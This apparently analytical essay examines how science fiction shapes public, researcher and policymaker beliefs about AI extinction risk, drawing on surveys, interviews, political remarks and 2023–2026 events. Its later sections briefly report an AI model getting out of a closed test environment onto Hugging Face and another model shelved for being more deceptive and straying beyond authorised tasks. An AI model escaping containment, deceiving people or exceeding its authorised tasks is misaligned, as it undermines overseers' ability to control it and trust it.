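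Experience with real AI seems to reduce the films' influence. The students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 relied less on science fiction than those interviewed earlier, and talked more about tools they had used, misinformation and jobs. Some felt that ChatGPT showed how much the films exaggerated, while others thought it made the films more plausible. Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues found something similar in 2013, when people who met a real robot adjusted the hopes and fears they had formed from films. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so other changes between the two periods may also have contributed to the difference.

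### Replacing the robots in the newspaper

Many people see the Terminator beside news stories without planning to watch the film. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that they linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s. Pintér thinks *Terminator 2*, released in 1991, was the likely reason. The press kept making the link after the film's success had passed. Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues studied the pictures that German newspapers and magazines print with articles about AI. In 2025 they criticised images from science fiction for making AI look human and raising unrealistic expectations of it.

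Some campaigners want editors to stop illustrating AI with humanlike robots and glowing brains. The Better Images of AI project, for example, offers free alternatives. Bingaman and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing the pictures alone would have little effect on public support for AI. But support is probably the wrong measure of success, because the stronger complaint about the usual pictures is that they show the wrong kind of danger, a hostile robot. The experiment included no question about what kind of danger people had in mind.

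The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions of AI. The two that worked best made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious. Overall, 21% of participants said that their understanding had changed. The better definitions should make people less likely to confuse a chatbot with a film AI such as HAL, but they might also lead some people to conclude that AI can do no harm because it only finds patterns.

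### Beliefs about extinction, and people who never saw the film

Most of these researchers measured support, fear, trust or willingness to buy something, not beliefs about extinction. Bingaman and colleagues told some people that AI could end humanity, but did not ask whether they believed it. One of their three questions was about public funding for AI research, which someone who fears extinction might favour to make AI safer. The average American's score of about 2.5 is therefore compatible with almost any view of the danger. Pollsters and experimenters began to ask about extinction more directly once AI companies were warning of it themselves.

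Very few researchers have followed the same people over time. Brewer and colleagues did so for about six months and Appel and colleagues for two weeks, but cultivation is supposed to take years. Pintér lists long-term studies among the main gaps in the research, along with experiments that test directly whether watching science fiction changes attitudes.

Even in better experiments, almost all the participants would already know these stories. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one of the Budapest students said. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw no picture had already been exposed to Skynet for 36 years, through jokes and headlines if not through the films. The experiment shows that one more reminder made little difference. To measure the effect of the earlier exposure, researchers would need a comparison group of people who had never heard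 of a robot uprising, and such people would be very hard to find in the United States.

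## What is known about fiction's influence on AI researchers

The people who build AI grew up with the same films as everyone else. Their beliefs matter more than most people's because they choose what to build and which dangers to test for, but far fewer studies have looked at fiction's influence on them than on the public. Most of the evidence comes from one small set of interviews and from famous founders' remarks about their favourite books.

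### What twenty researchers read

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2023), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They sorted the answers into six areas where literature played some part: choice of career, direction of research, life in the research community, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and ideas about what society might become.

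*Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of fiction's influence on researchers. One called Isaac Asimov's robot stories a key influence on wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Another, who worked on network technology, remembered the publication of William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a 1984 novel about hackers. The novel made the team think about a cooler interface, though it did not supply their research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with software that responds to emotion, thought that Agatha Christie's stories had improved her understanding of human behavior.

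One researcher cited *Madame Bovary* on ethics, and another cited Andrei Tarkovsky's films. On the future of society, researchers cited Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists whose way of life might be a model for a world without work. Dillon gives no example of a story making a researcher fear extinction or stop fearing it.

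*Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* also came up in the interviews. Dillon writes that such stories sometimes influence researchers, but that researchers also have to know them to talk to the public, if only to explain that their work is nothing like the film. Knowing the right books can also help a researcher fit in. One large British AI centre named two of its communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher took this to mean she ought to read them. Dillon worries that this may put off people who grew up with other books, since white British and American men wrote most of the works that dominated the interviews.

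The interviews show that fiction can play these roles, but not how often it does. The sample was small, at twenty people, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their work a pilot study. People who agree to discuss how their reading influenced them will usually name some influence. The Budapest students were poor judges of where their ideas came from, and there is no obvious reason to expect computer scientists to be better.

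Dillon is sceptical of the most popular accounts of fiction's influence. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in a story. Clarke's fictional space elevator is a clearer case of influence. It inspired Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying without success to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

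### The founders' favourite books

Big Think claims that behind almost every technology billionaire is a science-fiction novel he read as a teenager. For example, it pairs Bill Gates with *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Google's Sergey Brin with *Snow Crash*, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos with Iain M. Banks's Culture series. The last example does not fit, because Bezos was 23 when the first Culture novel came out in 1987.

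Banks's Culture is a rich civilisation of people and machines in which enormously intelligent computers called Minds make most of the important decisions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind admires the books. Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing vessels after Banks's starships and has called himself, in a post, a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about. In another post, from 2018, he said Asimov's *Foundation* series and the zeroth law were fundamental to the creation of SpaceX. In *Foundation*, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony to shorten the dark age that will follow. This plot is closer to Musk's reasons for wanting a city on Mars than to his fears about AI.

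Sam Altman's best-known reference to fiction is his one-word post "her" on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a lively spoken conversation. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which turns out to be talking to thousands of other people and finally leaves with the other AIs.

The Culture novels are hopeful, and the Mars trilogy mostly is. *The Terminator* is a warning. Asimov's robot stories are in between, since his robots are safe by design but the plots often depend on their rules causing something nobody wanted. *Her* is sad, though no hostile machine harms anyone in it. *Neuromancer* and *Snow Crash* describe societies that few people would want to live in. The network researcher took only an interface from *Neuromancer*, so an engineer can evidently borrow technology from a warning and ignore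 the rest.

If fiction has misled people who build AI, hopeful books may have done so by making rule by machines look comfortable. According to the blog Educating Silicon (2025), the Culture is by far the most common answer when people try to describe a good future with AI, although its humans are "in some senses disempowered". Some definitions of loss of control include people handing over power without a struggle, so a founder who hopes for the Culture may be aiming at something that other researchers would count as a failure.

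### Influence, taste or shorthand

At least three things could explain why people in AI talk about science fiction so much. The stories may have shaped their beliefs. People who already found intelligent machines exciting or frightening may have chosen books that matched that feeling. Or the stories may be useful shorthand, because a founder who says "Terminator" to a television presenter can refer to a familiar idea without explaining it.

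Dates can rule out some claims of influence. Altman had worked in Stanford's AI lab as a student years before *Her* came out, so the film did not start his interest in AI, though it could have affected the kind of product he wanted. For most founders, it is unclear whether the fiction or the interest came first, because the only evidence is what they say decades later. Letters and notebooks from the time would be better evidence. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, to trace literature's role in his life and work. Nobody can do the same for the current founders until they release their papers, but a lawsuit has already made some of their emails public.

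If people mentioned films mainly as shorthand for outsiders, films should come up more often in public remarks than in private ones. Musk's remarks fit this explanation, since he mentioned *The Terminator* on television and in court but not in his 2015 emails with Altman. The sample is small, and two people who had both seen the film would have no need to bring it up. Turing, Wiener and Good also cited stories alongside arguments that did not depend on them, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refers to fiction in his essays.

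Taste is the hardest explanation to rule out, as it was in the surveys of science-fiction fans. Researchers could test it by asking students, before they choose a subject, what they read and what they expect from AI, then questioning them again ten years later. They could also compare people who are equally keen on AI but grew up on different stories. If stories shape beliefs, Banks's readers should worry about different things from people raised on *The Terminator*, but the two groups should give much the same answers if the stories only reflect an interest in machines.

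So far, the best evidence that fiction influenced AI researchers concerns their choice of career. David Stork said that *2001* led him into science, and the robotics researcher in Dillon's study said something similar about Asimov. Both were describing their own lives, and a film can make a job look exciting without persuading anyone that its plot is likely. The evidence that stories gave researchers their beliefs about extinction is much weaker. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, not novels, prompted Bill Joy's alarm and Shane Legg's return to university.

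### Terminators in the Pentagon

Science fiction references can have consequences even if they don't change anyone's mind about the facts. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) collects remarks by senior American defence officials and calls their film references "rhetorical repertoires", or stocks of familiar images for explaining what is at stake. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an intelligent machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

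Selva used the film to raise a moral problem as well as the threat from other countries, while Work was mainly worried about falling behind. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". Officials could therefore use the same stories to support caution, competition or a request to be taken seriously, which suggests that they already had their purposes and used the stories to serve them.

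Reynolds fears that this language makes an arms race sound natural, since nobody wants to be the side without Terminators. He also thinks it hides the duller ways in which AI is already changing war, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. He has better evidence that officials use this language than that it hides anything. His own examples of Pentagon projects, including Project Maven, are systems for collecting and analysing data. Officials may have talked about Terminators in public, but they were paying for these systems, and Reynolds does not identify a budget or a weapon that the film changed. His complaint is more convincing when applied to the public, because people hear the speeches but seldom read the contracts.

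### What researchers say about extinction

Many AI researchers have estimates of the danger from AI that stories could have distorted. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability they gave for human extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

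The most general version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so it is misleading to say that researchers as a group believe in a 5% risk. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expects a future like the Culture could answer high or low, depending on how severe they think the humans' loss of power is.

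Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, received the survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some require respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine able to outperform people at every task. The general question above doesn't require that assumption. But if sceptics were more likely to decline the survey, as Dietterich did, its results will be too high.

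AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of the people who did not reply, or about 1,700 of the 20,000 researchers, stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the others who did not reply think like those who did, the median for all 20,000 would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers that AI Impacts received. On the extinction question at the end of the survey, that answer was still 5%. A boycott by a few hundred people like Dietterich would not lower the figure, though a much larger one would.

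The median was also 5% among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. This is good evidence that worried specialists did not produce the result by flooding the survey. But researchers who have barely thought about the subject have not worked out a probability. They may have taken 5% from headlines, colleagues or films, or may just regard it as a polite way to say "unlikely". The published comparisons do not distinguish these possibilities.

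Newer estimates of extinction risk have been slow to appear. In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon", and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. That month *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result measures what researchers want done, and someone could favour a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks and still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

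### Seventy-one futures, rated by experts and the public

The most detailed comparison of experts with the public comes from Germany. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They recruited 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

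On average the experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more useful. The order reversed for the most dramatic statements:

| Within ten years, AI … | Experts' likelihood rating | Public's likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
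| independently drives automobiles | +60 | +69 |

The public's rating of −20 for the destruction of humanity means that the average person chose a point just on the "will not happen" side of the middle. It cannot be compared with the 5% from AI Impacts, because these ratings are not probabilities and AI Impacts' general question had no ten-year limit. Each person saw only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each one.

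Some of the ratings look more like quick reactions than considered judgements, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. The public rated AI that destroys humanity as less of a personal risk (+42) than AI that supervises people's private lives (+67), which makes sense only if they were also thinking about how likely each one was. In Brauner and colleagues' figures, the public felt less negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity (−43 versus −81), although they write the opposite. Perhaps some of the public did not take the statement seriously.

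### Why the gap does not show who is wrong

Films are a possible explanation for the difference between the public and the experts. Some of the statements where the public's likelihood ratings were furthest above the experts' describe a machine that becomes conscious, sees people as a threat and escapes control, which is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*. Brauner and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they say that popular media often emphasise dystopian portrayals of AI.

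But a gap between two groups' estimates has at least two possible causes. Suppose the public puts the chance of some disaster at 15% and experts put it at 5%. Something may have frightened the public into guessing too high, or reassured the experts into guessing too low, or both groups may be wrong, as they would be if the right answer were 10%. The survey results would be identical in all three cases, and nobody knows the right answer for human extinction.

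Experts might plausibly be too calm for several reasons. People who think a technology will kill everyone are less likely to make a career of building it, and those who do build it have salaries and reputations that depend on it. Some also grew up reading Banks. Experts' far greater knowledge of how the systems work should count for a lot on a question such as whether AI will drive cars, but it counts for less on questions about machines that do not exist yet. Brauner and colleagues warn that experts are usually only slightly better forecasters than lay people.

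The size of the gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that the American public is far more concerned than AI experts about the growing use of AI. However, a survey comparing AI researchers with the British public, covered by Tech Brew (2025), concluded that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the technology are more impressed by it. Researchers in industry were somewhat more permissive than the public about letting companies train AI on any public data, while academics agreed with the public.

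An interested audience can be much more worried than either group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and the question was worded slightly differently, but having seen more films is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

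Asking AI systems cannot settle the disagreement either. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating a blend of what people had already written.

To show that fiction had misled one of the groups, researchers would need to measure what its members had read and watched, and link it to a checkable mistake. The German statements could be used for this, because the ten years they cover end in the 2030s. If researchers ran a similar survey and also asked about science fiction, they could see whether its heaviest readers had made the worst forecasts about self-driving cars or AI that runs companies. This would be better evidence than the gap alone, though it would not measure the readers' accuracy on extinction.

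### Whether the public learned its fear from experts

The comparison also assumes that experts and the public form their opinions separately, which Neri and Cozman (2019), cited by Brauner and colleagues, dispute. They studied Twitter messages about AI from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated AI risk with threats to human existence, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had occurred to cause this change, and Neri and Cozman attribute it to public warnings from well-known experts.

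The date suggests that films alone were not the cause, because *The Terminator* was already thirty years old. It fits Musk's remark about summoning the demon, made in October 2014, and Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC that December. But neither man was an AI researcher, so the term "expert" applies only loosely, and Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public. Musk's warning also drew on stories. Fiction may have reached the public through the people issuing the warnings, or it may have made audiences readier to believe them. A count of messages cannot separate these effects from the influence of the experts themselves.

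Polls from the autumn of 2026 fit Neri and Cozman's account, though they do not prove it. In September, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The next month, Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and about 80% thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. A single poll taken after a warning cannot show how many people were already worried, so pollsters would have to question the same people before and after the next warning.

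## 2023 to 2026: extinction warnings from AI companies and the charge of hype

OpenAI's 2015 launch statement did not mention extinction. Less than eight years later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about it. Critics have argued ever since that such warnings help the companies sell their technology.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed, as did a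 former president of Estonia and professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories.

The sentence is about priorities. It gives no probability, proposes no policy and does not explain how AI would kill anyone. Someone who thought nuclear war ten times as likely could still have signed it. The press release went further, with a headline putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the center kept the sentence short to unite people who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The sentence does not mention AI's benefits,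 so it contains only half of the dual-use framing.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private. If he was right, they signed because they believed it. They were also asking for regulation. Earlier that month Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", and he supported licences for companies that make the most advanced models. He and two colleagues also proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Licences would probably have burdened a small newcomer more than OpenAI, so Altman had reason to sign out of both fear and self-interest.

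The executives had been less willing to sign an open letter that March, in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. A pause would have delayed those companies' work on their largest models by half a year, whereas the sentence in May required nothing of them. The executives may still have been sincere, since anyone who believed that careful people should build AGI first could have refused to pause for fear that careless competitors would carry on.

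### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

One weekend in 2023, President Biden watched the Tom Cruise film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Biden signed the executive order on 30 October.

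The story closely resembles the one about Reagan and *WarGames* but is much weaker evidence of influence. Reagan asked a general a question and set officials to work, while Reed does not describe Biden asking for anything after the film. Biden had also discussed AI regulation with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, two months before the film reached cinemas. Boak and O'Brien describe months of further meetings, including two where the cabinet discussed AI.

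Biden had other reasons to worry. According to Reed, he had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. The order reflects these concerns more clearly than it reflects the Entity. For example, it told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

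The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". This is close to the dual-use framing, but the opening attributes the peril to "irresponsible use". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does cover models that could evade human control through deception. The Entity fits that description, but safety researchers had been describing such machines for years. The film probably gave Biden another vivid example of a danger he was already working on, and he would almost certainly have signed an order without it.

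### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

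Coxon also explained why people who feared the technology kept building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first. OpenAI's founders had used the same argument in 2015. Coxon replied that a rushed attempt at alignment needed "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought better ones were available. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

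Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The two men made different claims. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, around 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a 10% probability over the decade to 2036, which is slightly more than 1% a year if spread evenly. His 10% is at least twice the median of 5% that AI Impacts found among researchers, although its question had no ten-year limit. Hubinger did not show how he reached the figure. Shane Legg was franker about the uncertainty in 2011, when he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe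 50%".

When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had got out of a closed test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. The British science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, considers this a very weak answer. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

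But the operators were not paying attention, and Wiener had warned in 1960 that an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Ball is right that the incident is weak evidence of an extinction risk. It also does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

Coxon also compared the development of AI to *The Terminator*, saying it "doesn't look that different" (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). His resignation posts mention no film. They describe systems that can "hack anything" and acquire money and power, which conveys what he feared better than the film's robots do. The film was probably shorthand for a television audience, as it seems to have been for Musk.

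### Frankenstein in Washington

Politicians on both sides of the argument invoked Frankenstein. Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, that American lawmakers wanted AI rules in place before the November elections. The quotation in the headline presents AI developers' own alarm as a reason to act.

Vice President JD Vance used Frankenstein to argue against regulation. On the *All-In* podcast, he asked why AI industry leaders were saying they had "built Frankenstein" and then calling for world governance. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said (*Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, Times of Oman, 2026). He added that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking while companies that wanted tools to protect themselves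 could not get them. He also told Americans that they "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026).

Marc Andreessen had mentioned Frankenstein to make fear of AI look silly. Vance was willing to suppose that the monster was real, and blamed its maker. Mary Shelley's novel partly supports him, since Frankenstein is the scientist and his creature becomes violent after he abandons it. But Coxon and his former colleagues all understood that a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors. Vance's defensive tools would help against human hackers, but would be less useful against a system that its own developer could not control.

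Vance was also unsure about the companies' motives. He said everyone he knew thought Amodei was earnest and not seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies get the government to write rules that suit them. But in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September, Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse". Perhaps he trusted Amodei more than the rest of the industry.

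### What the September polls measured

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives more results from the *Politico* poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause development. Landymore's headline goes too far, because someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

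Other polls that month suggest that extinction was not people's main worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In dual-use terms, they feared misuse more than loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They also had little confidence in either political party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

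*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. A Bloomberg journalist described it as a year's worth of change in one week. The chart is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, so his posts had very little time to influence the numbers. A think tank has criticised the firm, which is aligned with the Democrats, for asking leading questions about AI.

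Public concern was already high. The Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023 cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. The small increase to 64% means little because the questions differed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The figure has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Politics is a more likely explanation for this gap than films, because a Republican administration was telling people not to worry, whereas *The Terminator* has been available to both groups for forty years.

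### The case that the warnings are hype

In the *Politico* poll, 26% of Americans said that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. The best critics of the warnings do not claim this. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risk may be real and the fear sincere, but argues that the warnings are still advertising. He says that because AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, investors need to believe they are paying for the most powerful technology in history. He argues that describing a machine as able to wipe out civilisation also suggests that it can handle routine tasks such as work emails. He compares Coxon's posts with the pause letter of March 2023, which made similar warnings before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment.

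On this view, the warnings also work because nobody questions the people who give them. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of a BBC interview with Hinton, who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." and did not ask how anyone had arrived at the number. Ball blames the assumption that people who make a technology must know best. He argues that the industry has taken advantage of this assumption and of a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told him that warnings like Coxon's tap into "our very primal fears".

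Ball thinks this way of talking also hides who is responsible. Reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" turned the company's failure to secure its test into a story about a machine's character. This is a weakness of the idea of loss of control. Because the idea describes harm that nobody chose, people can easily conclude that nobody is to blame.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is harsher. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes an earlier post in which she wrote that when "AI bros" shout about a monster, people should "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". In that cartoon, the monster usually turns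 out to be a crook in a costume. Bender is also drawing on fiction, and her comparison suggests that the people giving the warning know the danger isn't real, which Serazio and Ball do not claim.

Bender also argues that current AI tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*. This is a good reason not to picture HAL, but weaker grounds for ruling out loss of control, which does not require a machine to feel anything.

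Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize the goal of building AGI itself. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace it to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they say have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements produced both the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but can't test a system that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

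An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and Wiener's arguments about speed and purpose did not come from these movements. The argument about testing is much stronger because it does not depend on the danger being imaginary, and many people who fear extinction could accept it.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

The warnings began before the companies had products to sell, which counts against the charge that they invented the danger as marketing. Legg gave his estimate when DeepMind was a year old, and before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Coxon says that executives use milder words with the press than in private. Nobody can check those conversations, but OpenAI's launch statement was also milder than Altman's own posts. Musk saw that statement as a way to recruit, so the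 founders would likely have mentioned extinction there if they had thought it made good advertising.

This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but it does not affect Serazio's argument. He does not doubt that people believe what they say, and a company can repeat a sincere warning more often once it learns that the warning is useful.

Serazio's argument fits poorly with his own evidence. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". The advertisements he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. The companies seem to want AI to look helpful and harmless. He could reply that talk of extinction is aimed at investors, but voters hear it too, and companies trying to impress shareholders would have reason to avoid a campaign that leaves 48% of Americans wanting to pause their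 product.

Serazio also writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. On that definition, anything a worried executive says in public seems to count as advertising. His claim would be easier to assess as a prediction about investors. Researchers could give investors two descriptions of the same company, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and ask what they would pay for its shares. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 is less informative. The Associated Press reported that it was the largest on record, so the warnings did not frighten investors away, but its size does not show that they attracted any.

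The document that Anthropic filed in October for the share sale is a weak test of sincerity, even though American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in such a filing. Investors are much more likely to sue over a danger that the company left out than over one that it listed and that never happened. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, so a mention of human extinction would be evidence of their caution, and an omission would be more surprising.

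### What the warnings have cost

Warnings about AI are more convincing when the people or companies giving them also act against their own interests. Coxon left his job and the industry. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it did poorly in safety tests.

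Some of these sacrifices are better evidence than others. Anthropic's limits on who could use its hacking tools, which Vance complained about, may well have been prudent, but customers could also infer from them how powerful the tools were. OpenAI's decision is harder to explain as advertising. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, and no company wants customers to think that about its products. The sacrifice was fairly small, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

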